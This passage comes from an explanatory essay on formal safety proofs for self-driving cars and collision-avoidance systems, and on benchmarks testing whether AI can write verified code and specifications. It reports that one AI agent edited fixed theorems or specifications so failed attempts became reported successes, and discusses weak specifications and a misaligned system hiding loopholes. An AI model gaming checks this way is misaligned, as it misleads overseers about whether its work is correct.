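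The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore chose a weaker goal. The car should never cause an accident, and it should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It formalises one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. They built it from five rules:

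1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in dangerously close to other cars.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because testing would take too long. People cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that level of safety on the road, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and then start again whenever it changed the planning software.

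### The minimum following distance

To follow the first rule, a car has to keep far enough behind the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)).

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at no less than b. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

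Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 30 + 1 + 32²/8 = 159 metres to stop, and the front car needs 30²/16 = 56.25 metres. The gap must therefore be 102.75 metres. Changing only the assumption about the front car's brakes gives these results:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum gap |
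|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| No limit | 159 m |

If the designers assume the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it actually brakes at 10 m/s², the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, a car that kept the 103-metre gap would hit the stopped car in front at about 34 km/h. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no value is both completely safe and practical, and they want regulators to choose one.

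A short proof shows that the rear car never hits the front car. Before any collision, there must be a moment when the gap stops being safe. At that moment, the rear car starts the proper response defined in RSS, which is to respond within the time ρ and then brake by at least b. By the definition of the safe gap, this prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car stays still until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again, so it covers the whole journey.

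The proof also relies on RSS's convention that the rear car is responsible for the gap. This lets each car work out its proper response to every other car separately and then obey the strictest result. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car with a braking car ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The convention needs exceptions, though, because most people would blame a front car that rolled backwards down a hill into the car behind it.

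### A monitor and a fallback

The proof doesn't depend on how the car decides where to go. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes RSS as a control envelope: at a safe distance, the car may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits, and otherwise it has to carry out the proper response. A simplified program for the example might look like this:

```python
def control(gap, v, u, planner):
    if gap > safe_gap(v, u):
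        return min(planner(), 2)   # the planner decides, up to 2 m/s²
    return -4                      # brake until the gap is safe
```

The planner could be a huge neural network that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works. As long as the program runs often enough to respond within a second, the proof relies only on the formula, the 2 m/s² limit on acceleration and the rule that the car brakes when the gap is unsafe. The chess checker described earlier works the same way.

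*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the fallback's proper responses can be harsh, which reduces comfort and uses more fuel. Passengers may tolerate that if it happens rarely, but a car that brakes whenever somebody cuts in front of it would be unpleasant to ride in, so designers also want a planner that seldom needs the fallback.

### Who chooses the numbers?

In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) released IEEE 2846, a standard on what automated vehicles should assume about other road users. For each of several common situations, it lists the assumptions designers have to consider. When following another vehicle, for example, they must assume some limit on how hard it brakes. An overview by IEEE (2022) gives these limits as symbols, without values. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as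 "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

German rules let designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 10 m/s². In early 2022, the overview could list only two such assumptions in regulation, including this one.

It is harder to set a limit on how fast pedestrians might move. The overview cites research in which the fastest walkers reached 1.8 metres per second, and gives a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for someone running across a junction, which is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A person five metres from the car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds at the lower speed and 0.4 seconds at the higher one. Assuming the higher speed would force cars to drive very slowly past every pavement, but a rule that assumed walking speed would not guarantee safety when a child ran after a ball.

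IEEE later published guidance on how to choose and check such values. The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, says that the 2022 standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. These exclusions are large, but the working group states them openly. Because the standard tells designers which assumptions to state, a regulator can question specific assumptions.

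Engineers also use RSS for testing. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) trains an AI agent to create dangerous traffic situations for tests and uses the RSS distance as one of the metrics that determine the agent's reward. For this purpose, the formula only has to measure danger well, so it can be useful even if some of its assumptions are false.

### Ice, trucks and comets

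*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that RSS needs correct measurements as well as correct physics, and that driving conditions vary enormously. If ice reduces the rear car's braking in the earlier example from 4 m/s² to 1 m/s², while the front car is on a dry stretch and can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap grows from 103 metres to 487. Always keeping that distance would be impractical, so the paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions and proving the car safe in each. The car would then have to detect which region it was in, which is difficult when a hazard such as black ice is hard to see.

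The paper also proposes a new formula for cases that the original analysis left out. The original proof compares where the two cars stop, which is enough only if the front car can brake harder than the rear one. For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² is following a truck travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car responds instantly, the original formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres. But if both brake fully at the same time, the car gets 12.5 metres closer to the truck before their speeds match, so from that gap it would hit the truck while both were still moving. The original theorem is correct, but an engineer who copied its formula without the braking condition could build a dangerous car.

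Safety proofs for self-driving cars also depend on assumptions about everything else on the road. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that its proof requires every participant, not only the self-driving car, to obey certain principles of responsibility. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* adds an assumption that it calls "no comet", because its example contains only two cars in a single lane. Most people would accept leaving out comets, but the example also leaves out hazards such as a tree falling across the road, which is harder to justify.

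### Specifying the car instead of its camera

The formula assumes the gap is known, but a car has to estimate it from cameras and other sensors, usually with neural networks. As with the clinic's rash detector, nobody can write an exact specification for a network that recognises pedestrians. Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, and other colleagues have argued that engineers should therefore start with a specification for the whole vehicle, such as a minimum distance from any obstacle, and use it to work out what each component has to do.

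A car that drives through a town at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 7.5 + 15²/12, or about 26 metres. To avoid hitting someone standing in the road, the car must detect an obstacle there before it gets within 26 metres. It doesn't matter if the detector misses the person at 80 metres, or classifies the person as a postbox, as long as the car brakes for postboxes. The specification for the whole vehicle shows which of the detector's mistakes are dangerous, and many are harmless.

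This makes the requirement on the detector much weaker, but the proof still assumes that the detector notices every person within 26 metres. Checking that assumption means testing the detector on real streets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to look for each object. If each one makes a dangerous mistake about once in 30,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They calculate that engineers could check this with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The calculation fails if something like heavy fog affects both systems at once.

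*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a second trained network in place of the missing definition. The specification might require the first network to slow the car whenever the second recognises a stop sign. A regulator could supply the second network, but somebody would still have to decide whether to trust it.

### When the rules conflict

A car that follows only RSS could drive on the wrong side of an empty road. Driving also involves traffic laws, courtesy and local habits, which sometimes conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, and each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it.

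Suppose a cyclist has fallen in front of the car, and the car can brake in its lane or swerve into the empty lane beside it:

| Rule, in order of priority | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hit people | Hits the cyclist at 10 km/h | No violation |
| Don't cross a solid line | No violation | Crosses it for 20 metres |
| Don't jolt the passengers | Hard braking | Sharp turn |

An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Swerving over a solid line is therefore better than causing an injury, however far the car crosses the line. The designers could rank these outcomes without deciding how many metres over the line are as bad as one injury.

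Designers can also leave two rules unranked. If nobody has decided whether staying off the solid line matters more than making way for an ambulance, the rulebook doesn't rank crossing the line against blocking the ambulance, and the designers can see that they have a decision to make. Censi and colleagues also identify which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, which is useful when a company takes its cars to a country with different driving habits.

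Strict priorities work less well with small risks. If the first rule measured the chance of hitting a person, any journey would rank below staying parked, because even careful driving carries some risk. The designers would have to choose a level below which risks count as zero, just as they had to choose a cutoff when defining harm.

### Collision warnings for pilots

When two aircraft get dangerously close, an onboard system can tell a pilot to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a new generation of this system, ACAS X, to replace TCAS. Its core is a table that scores each piece of advice in each situation. The designers calculated the scores by computer, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot, so the table is a compromise between safety and convenience.

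Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, set out to find when this advice is safe. The table was too large to verify directly, so they wrote a separate model of the two aircraft and worked out from it when each piece of advice prevents a near collision. Their safety property is:

at every moment, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically.

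Their model makes these assumptions:

- Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, also climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The pilot starts to follow the advice within a fixed delay, which is 5 seconds for most advice in the ACAS X specification.
- The pilot then changes the aircraft's vertical speed by at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until it is in the advised range. The pilot may do more than the advice requires.

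Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and the system tells one pilot to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds immediately but does only what the advice requires, the aircraft reaches that rate in about 3 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds first, the intruder must be more than about 11,050 feet away.

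Jeannin and colleagues proved such conditions with a theorem prover. They used symbols for the speeds, delays and accelerations so that others could reuse the result for later versions of the system. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses one of their theorems as a test case.

They then compared the conditions with the advice in version 13 of the table, which covers 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. This took ten computers about eight days. In about 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion cases with no earlier warning in force, the table's advice did not meet the conditions, although other advice would have. Many of these cases were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. When they allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on what they assumed about the pilot.

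In one of the failures, the protected aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second, and the two are closing at 200 feet per second. If neither pilot reacts, they pass each other after 20 seconds, about 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off about 70 feet above the starting height, and the intruder would pass only about 30 feet overhead unless the system changed its advice in time. The ACAS X team had already found this problem through simulation and was working on a correction.

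The comparison is impressive because it used a short formula to find bad advice in a table that no person could read. But Jeannin and colleagues describe it as a thorough test, not a verification. It covered only the situations stored in the table, while the real system also calculates scores for situations in between, and it assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were.

The intruder may also turn or change its rate of climb. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) model the encounter as a game and prove that the other pilot can avoid a collision even if the intruder makes the worst possible moves. They had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy guarantees escape from a more agile aircraft.

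The weakest assumption is probably that pilots follow the advice, and the theorem doesn't cover those who don't. According to The Air Current, the FAA said that 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, and that fewer do so near the ground. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and TCAS gave conflicting instructions.

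TCAS also gives no instructions to climb or descend close to the ground. Slides by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) give the limits as 1,100 feet for a climbing aircraft and 900 feet for a descending one. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in 2025, the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The crew received only a general traffic alert, about 20 seconds before the collision. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that investigators thought versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. Low altitude is difficult for any such system because an instruction to descend may send the aircraft into the ground.

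### What a general assistant lacks

These proofs need very little information about the world. The RSS rule for following another car uses the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and the ACAS X table has seven dimensions. The laws of motion limit how quickly a situation can get worse for any car or aircraft. The clinic's program, however, receives a message in ordinary language, and no equation limits what a parent will do after reading the reply.

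Drivers, insurers and courts have also spent generations working out who is to blame for a crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could start from a rule most people already accept, although they still had to deal with cars that roll backwards. People have not agreed on who is to blame when a chatbot's plausible answer leaves out one symptom and a tired parent misreads it. A company could write its own convention into the specification, but it would be tempted to choose one that blames the parent.

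A car in danger can usually brake, although braking on ice can cause an accident. An AI assistant asked about a feverish child can refuse to answer or say "call a doctor", but refusing is dangerous if the child has meningitis, and sending every feverish child to hospital spreads infections. An AI agent moving a company's records to a new database can't always stop safely either, because stopping halfway may leave both copies unusable. Engineers can design some of these jobs so that stopping is safe, for example by keeping the old database until the new one is complete. But they would have to do this separately for each kind of job, and a general assistant takes on jobs its designers never considered.

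A monitor also needs a measurable warning sign. The gap in front of a car always becomes unsafe before a collision, but a reassuring reply to a parent can look exactly the same whether the child has meningitis or a cold.

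## Can AI systems write and check the specifications?

Engineers wrote the safety rules for cars and aircraft by hand, and each set covers only one narrow kind of danger. A general assistant would need far more sets. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI progress to make good specifications easier to create. They suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise the ones people propose, and find cases where two candidate specifications differ.

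The last of these would help people who can't read formal logic. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two rules for babies under three months:

- Rule A: if the temperature is 38 °C or more now, the advice is "Go to hospital now."
- Rule B: if the temperature has been 38 °C or more at any time in the past day, the advice is "Go to hospital now."

An AI system could point out that a baby who had a temperature of 38.4 °C last night and has 37.1 °C this morning gets the hospital message only under Rule B. A doctor can decide what should happen to that baby without seeing either formula, and the clinic can then use the rule that matches her answer.

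Andrew Dickson, whose objections to world models came up earlier, doubts that AI will help much. He accepts that it is getting better at proving theorems, but he thinks the hardest parts are the modelling and specification that come first, and he sees much less evidence of progress there. He also argues that artificial general intelligence, as most people define it, would only match a human expert. Human experts have put millions of hours into the physics, biology and proof systems that formal safety guarantees need, and they are still far from the goal. He therefore expects major help only from superintelligent AI, which would come too late.

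The argument about experts is weaker than it looks, because an AI system that only matched an expert could still be much cheaper and run in thousands of copies. Cost is a main reason people write so few specifications. But extra labour doesn't help when people disagree about what the specification should require. Dickson's claim that AI helps more with proofs than with specifications is easier to test, and since 2024 researchers have measured how well AI does both on small programs.

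### Code and proofs from a given specification

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verification tool for Rust code) from programming exercises, older benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software. One task is binary addition, where the output must be a string of bits representing the sum of the two input numbers. Unlike the Dafny proof for the extracted adder, this specification covers numbers of any length.

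In each test, the model received a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. A script inserted the model's answer and ran the checker. If the checker rejected the answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five times on most tasks.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
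| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models usually wrote the code with little trouble but failed on the proofs. Dafny's automatic prover does much of the proving itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did worst in Lean because their Lean training data was mainly mathematics and included few proofs about programs.

AI has improved quickly at this kind of work. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model only has to supply the hints the prover needs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues report 96%, but they count a program as solved if any of several models solved it.

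These scores measure whether the code meets the specification, which can be wrong. The researchers inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. The share among all tasks may be lower, since a weak specification is usually easier to satisfy and so more likely to produce a success.

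### From a description to a specification

Autoformalisation means translating ordinary language into a formal language by machine. Most benchmarks for verified code don't test it, because they supply the specification. Two exceptions, both in Lean, appeared in 2025.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 161 adapted programming exercises. Each has an English description and a human-written reference specification, which the model doesn't see while writing its own. The model has to write a specification and prove that it is equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. Each model had ten minutes per exercise. Between 71% and 87% of the specifications were valid Lean, but no model proved more than three of them equivalent to the reference. The only exercise on which any model completed both stages asked for the sum of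 two whole numbers. Its reference requires that result − x − y = 0, a form the researchers chose so that a model couldn't copy "x + y" from the specification into the program.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored the three skills separately on 189 tasks. With one attempt at each, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them, good specifications for 52.3% and valid proofs for 4.9%. Neither these scores nor CLEVER's show whether specifications or proofs are harder to write. In VERINA, o3 succeeded at specifications about ten times as often as at proofs, which seems to contradict Dickson, but the two werecheck​ed differently. Lean checked the proofs for every possible input, while the researchers judged most of the specifications by trying them on test cases. CLEVER has the opposite problem, because a model could write a perfect specification and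 still fail if it couldn't supply an equivalence proof.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reran CLEVER with AI agents, which can run Lean, read its error messages and revise their work. The language models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

| Exercises passed, out of 161 | Best result in 2025 | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 3 | 67 |
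| Program proved to meet the reference | 14 | 105 |
| Both | 1 | 59 |

Better models account for only part of this improvement. The agents also had at least an hour for each step, and the figures of 67 and 59 count every exercise that Claude passed in at least one of three rounds. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, would probably do better.

The agents often failed because the reference was wrong. Sosso and colleagues found arguably erroneous references in 80 of the 161 exercises, and the CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's work.

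In 48 of the 80, the error was a slip in using Lean. The most common slip was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, suppose a function takes a whole number n and should return a list of n items whenever n isn't negative. The correct specification and the mistaken one look almost the same:

n ≥ 0 → length(result) = n

n ≥ 0 ∧ length(result) = n

When n is −1, the first requires nothing, but the second requires −1 to be at least 0, so no program can satisfy it for every input. In twelve other references, a missing pair of brackets changed the meaning. Most of the remaining errors were about the task itself, and in 21 references the author had misinterpreted the description.

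The 80 or so exercises with sound references allow a fairer comparison of the two skills, because both require a proof in Lean. GPT-5.4 proved its program correct in 72 of 78 cases and, in its better round, proved its specification equivalent to the reference in 55 of 80. Claude succeeded on 70 of 78 programs and 58 of 80 specifications. Writing the intended specification was therefore still harder than writing a program that satisfied it, as Dickson would expect.

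Often, though, the agent's specification was a reasonable reading of an unclear description. One exercise asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without saying whether 3-5-2024 is acceptable, so a human expert could have failed it too. For 159 of the 161 exercises, Claude wrote a specification that the agents considered a defensible reading. This figure is less reliable because the agents were judging their own work, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them well reasoned.

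The researchers also asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of 105 exercises. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 matched a reference, and those covered only 11 exercises. AI can generate many readings of an instruction, but they may not include the one its author intended.

So Dickson was too pessimistic about specifications for short functions with a clear purpose. AI agents now write them well and find mistakes in those that people wrote. But all these tasks concern input–output properties, and none needs a world model or a definition of harm. The benchmarks provide no evidence about Dickson's main examples, which were viruses and disinformation.

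### The election program that always returns 0

Checking a specification is harder than checking a proof, because a specification has to match what somebody wants, and a proof checker can't test that.

FVAPPS is a collection of 4,715 programming tasks with specifications written by a language model. Thakur and colleagues use one of its tasks to show how little such a specification can require. In the task, there are n voters, and voter i will vote for you if you pay them pᵢ coins, or for free once mᵢ other people are voting for you. The program has to calculate the fewest coins needed to get every vote.

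Suppose there are three voters:

| Voter | Votes for free after | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 other vote | 5 |
| 2 | 2 other votes | 10 |
| 3 | 2 other votes | 8 |

If you buy voter 3 for 8 coins, voter 1 joins for free because you have one vote, and then voter 2 joins because you have two. Buying only voter 1 is cheaper, but then nobody else joins, so the answer is 8.

The specification for this task consists of four theorems about the program:

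1. The answer is never negative.
2. The answer is never more than the total price of all the voters.
3. If every voter needs 0 other votes, the answer is 0.
4. For a single voter who needs 0 other votes and costs 5 coins, the answer is 0.

All four theorems are true of a correct program, but also of one that ignores its input and always returns 0, and each proof takes about one line. For the three voters in the example, the theorems allow any answer from 0 to 23.

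None of the theorems contains the word that matters most in the description, which is "minimum". To add it, we can call a set of voters winning if buying exactly those voters eventually gets you every vote. The specification should then say:

some winning set costs exactly as much as the answer, and no winning set costs less.

The program that returns 0 fails this for the three voters, because the only set that costs nothing is the empty set, which wins no votes.

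When Bursuc and colleagues tested vericoding on FVAPPS, GPT-5 solved 38% of the tasks, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. They reported this result separately because the weak specifications allow trivial solutions. The score alone could therefore overstate how good GPT-5 is at these problems.

### What each check misses

Several kinds of check can catch a bad specification. The election task shows how each of them can fail:

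| Check | What happens with the election specification |
|---|---|
| Try correct outputs | It accepts 8, so it passes. |
| Try wrong outputs | It rejects 100 but accepts 0, so the result depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. |
| Prove it equivalent to a reference | The proof fails, but somebody has to write a correct reference first. |
| Translate it back into English | The translation contains only true statements, and a reader has to notice that "minimum" is missing. |
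| Ask an expert to read it | The expert has to notice the same omission. |

Ye and colleagues give exact definitions of the two ways in which a specification can be wrong. Let Q(x, y) mean that the reference accepts the output y for the input x, and let Q′(x, y) mean the same for the model's specification. For all valid inputs and all outputs, Q′ is sound if

Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y),

which means that it accepts no wrong outputs. It is complete if

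Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y),

which means that it rejects no right ones. The election specification is complete but not sound. Correct outputs can only reveal that a specification is incomplete, so Ye and colleagues also made wrong outputs for each task by altering correct ones. One of their tasks is to remove the third number from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The correct output is 1, 2, 4, 5, and the wrong ones include 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 4. A typical task has 5 tests of correct behaviour and 12 of incorrect behaviour. These still catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. When another group tested CLEVER's references automatically, its tests flagged only 18 of them as defective.

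Testers can also change a few lines of the program itself so that it does something wrong, and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues did this when they disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed. But the method finds a gap only if the testers break a feature that the specification omits, and if they had thought of that feature, they could probably have added it.

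Trying to write a program and prove that it meets the specification reveals a specification that no program can satisfy, but it can miss other flaws. In 34 of CLEVER's 81 flawed exercises (the 80 with bad references and one with a faulty helper function), Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

A proof of equivalence has a gap of its own. In CLEVER, the theorem is:

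for every program f, f meets P on all inputs if and only if f meets Q on all inputs.

Suppose P requires a list with −1 items for some input, and Q requires a number that is both even and odd. No program f can meet either specification, so both sides of the theorem are false for every f, which makes the theorem true. P and Q then count as equivalent even though they are unrelated. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a program that provably meets each specification, which would rule out this case.

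Translating the specification back into English helps people who can't read Lean. However, the translator may write what the formula was supposed to mean instead of what it actually means. If a missing pair of brackets has changed a rule about newborns, the translator could still write the intended rule, and the doctor would approve the faulty specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train AI systems to translate between ordinary and formal language. One model translates informal mathematics into formal statements, and another tries to prove them. If a statement can be proved, and is as useful for proving other statements as the informal original was, they would count the translation as correct and train on it. This seems reasonable for mathematics, where mathematicians have already proved the original statement and know how it supports others. It could work badly for safety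 specifications. Weak statements are easier to prove than strong ones, so a translator that learned from successful proofs might learn to leave things out. The usefulness requirement limits this in mathematics, but nobody uses safety specifications such as "the program does not harm patients" to prove other theorems.

One AI system can check another's work. Sosso and colleagues based their list of flawed exercises on Claude's findings, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi, working separately, also judged the reference wrong in 77 of the same 81 exercises. GPT-5.4 also judged it wrong in eight exercises where it was sound, mostly because it treated a debatable reading as a mistake. A second check like this takes little effort and would have prevented many of the mistakes in CLEVER. But each agent had a description and examples to compare with the specification.

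### Most software has no specification

Mike Dodds of Galois, the verification company that wrote about the Wi-Fi attack, argues that most software has no specification to formalise. This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks because each task starts with a description of what the program should do. Ye and colleagues found that some of their original descriptions were too short and ambiguous to base a specification on, so they rewrote them by hand. The typical description now uses 110 words to describe a program of only nine lines.

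Programmers of larger systems rarely have anything like that. Suppose the clinic has used the same appointment program for fifteen years. Nobody decided what should happen if two parents book the last appointment in the same second, but the program does something, and the receptionists are used to it. An AI system writing the specification would find the code, an old manual and some complaints, all of which disagree. It could ask the staff, but they would have to decide things nobody had needed to decide before.

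Sometimes the only available specification is the program itself. Thakur and colleagues left out an exercise about MD5, a standard algorithm for turning a file into a short string of characters. The right output is whatever the algorithm produces, so a specification would have to repeat the computation. Other exercises are simple to describe but involve hard mathematics. In one, the program must find the nth Fibonacci number that is also prime. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody can prove that the program always finds one.

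These difficulties suggest giving the tools to people who know the subject. This was the plan of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Experts would use new software, with help from AI, to write world models and specifications for a field such as power grid control. AI would then look for solutions and prove that they met the specifications.

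It makes sense to leave the decisions to experts, since an engineer who runs a power grid knows which failures matter. AI could take over the notation, which caused more than half of the bad references in CLEVER, but the engineer would still have to check whether the formal statement, or someone's translation of it, matches what she intended. CLEVER's annotators often failed to do this for exercises that a beginner could program, even though they wrote the formulas themselves.

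### Can people trust a specification that AI wrote?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan allows an untrusted AI system to write both the code and the proof, because a trusted checker will reject any mistakes. This protection disappears if the system also writes the specification. The system can then make the proof easy by writing a specification that requires very little, as in the election task, and the checker will accept the result.

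An AI system can do this without bad intentions. In early runs of the CLEVER experiment, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewriting the fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then wrote software that detected such changes and restored the original text. Bursuc and colleagues also prevent models from changing a specification, since a model could otherwise replace a requirement with "true". Such measures work well once a trusted specification exists, but they can't protect one that the AI system is still writing.

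In Ye and colleagues' hardest test, the model writes both the specification and the code. It must then prove the code correct against a human-written reference specification, because otherwise it could write the same thing twice and prove that the two copies agree. Outside a benchmark there is no such reference, and if one existed, nobody would need the model's specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that works only with a theorem prover and learns only from mathematics and computer science. It would have no significant knowledge of the outside world, which would limit its ability to seek power. This is a sensible design for a system that writes proofs, but a system that writes specifications for the clinic has to know about the outside world, including babies, fevers and frightened parents.

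People could also audit everything the AI system writes, as at Level 5 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. If the clinic's specification had a thousand rules and each took 40 minutes to check (the time people took to write and review each reference in CLEVER), the audit would take one person about 17 working weeks. A hospital could pay for that, but half of CLEVER's references were wrong even after people had spent that long on each. Checking each rule separately also wouldn't reveal missing rules or conflicts between rules.

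An AI system can add to a specification more safely than it can write a whole one. Suppose people write a specification S and the AI system proposes an extra requirement C. Any program that satisfies both still satisfies S, so C can't permit anything that S forbids. But C can exclude the good programs. If S requires the hospital message for feverish newborns, and C says that no child over three months gets that message, every program that satisfies both will withhold it from an older child with meningitis. People therefore have to read C, but they don't have to check S again, as long as the AI system can't change the definitions of the words in S.

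AI systems can help most safely in ways that people can check without trusting them. When an AI system finds a case where two rules differ, or a program that meets the specification but does something terrible, a person can examine the example and judge it for themselves. Like proofs, such examples can be hard to find but easy to recognise. Several AI systems from different companies could compete to find them, and only one would need to be honest and capable.

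But people learn much less if the systems find nothing. A misaligned system could leave a loophole unreported so that it stays in the specification, and systems trained on similar text might all overlook the same one. The doctor can decide what should happen to a baby whose fever has gone by morning only if somebody asks her about that case.

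## Can a safety specification be learned, or left uncertain, instead of written?

A doctor who can't write an exact rule for dangerous rashes can still sort a thousand photos into dangerous and harmless ones. Some researchers want a machine to learn part of the safety specification from this kind of human judgment, so that nobody has to write a complete definition of harm. Others would use many possible definitions at once, or replace "causes no harm" with a stricter condition that is easier to state.

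### Neural networks inside the specification

At Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, people write the top of the specification in logic, and trained networks determine what counts as a "person" or "injured". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* calls these specification networks. Suppose a hospital has trained one, g, to recognise dangerous rashes. The clinic's specification could then be:

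for every photo p, if g(p) = "dangerous", then the program's advice is "Go to hospital now."

This is exact, because g is a fixed calculation, and a prover could establish it for every photo. But it concerns g's output and not the rash itself. Suppose parents send 100,000 photos, of which 1,000 show a dangerous rash. If g misses 3% of the dangerous rashes and wrongly flags 1% of the other photos, the proof guarantees this:

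| What the photo shows | Output of g | Photos | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rash | "dangerous" | 970 | The hospital message |
| Dangerous rash | "harmless" | 30 | Nothing |
| No dangerous rash | "dangerous" | 990 | The hospital message, unnecessarily |
| No dangerous rash | "harmless" | 98,010 | Nothing |

So the program misses at most 30 dangerous rashes. If it also runs its own detector, which misses 3% for unrelated reasons, it will catch about 29 of those 30. But if both networks learned mainly from photos of light skin, they may miss rashes on the same children with dark skin. The paper therefore recommends training the specification network on different data from the network it checks, and preferably giving it a different design.

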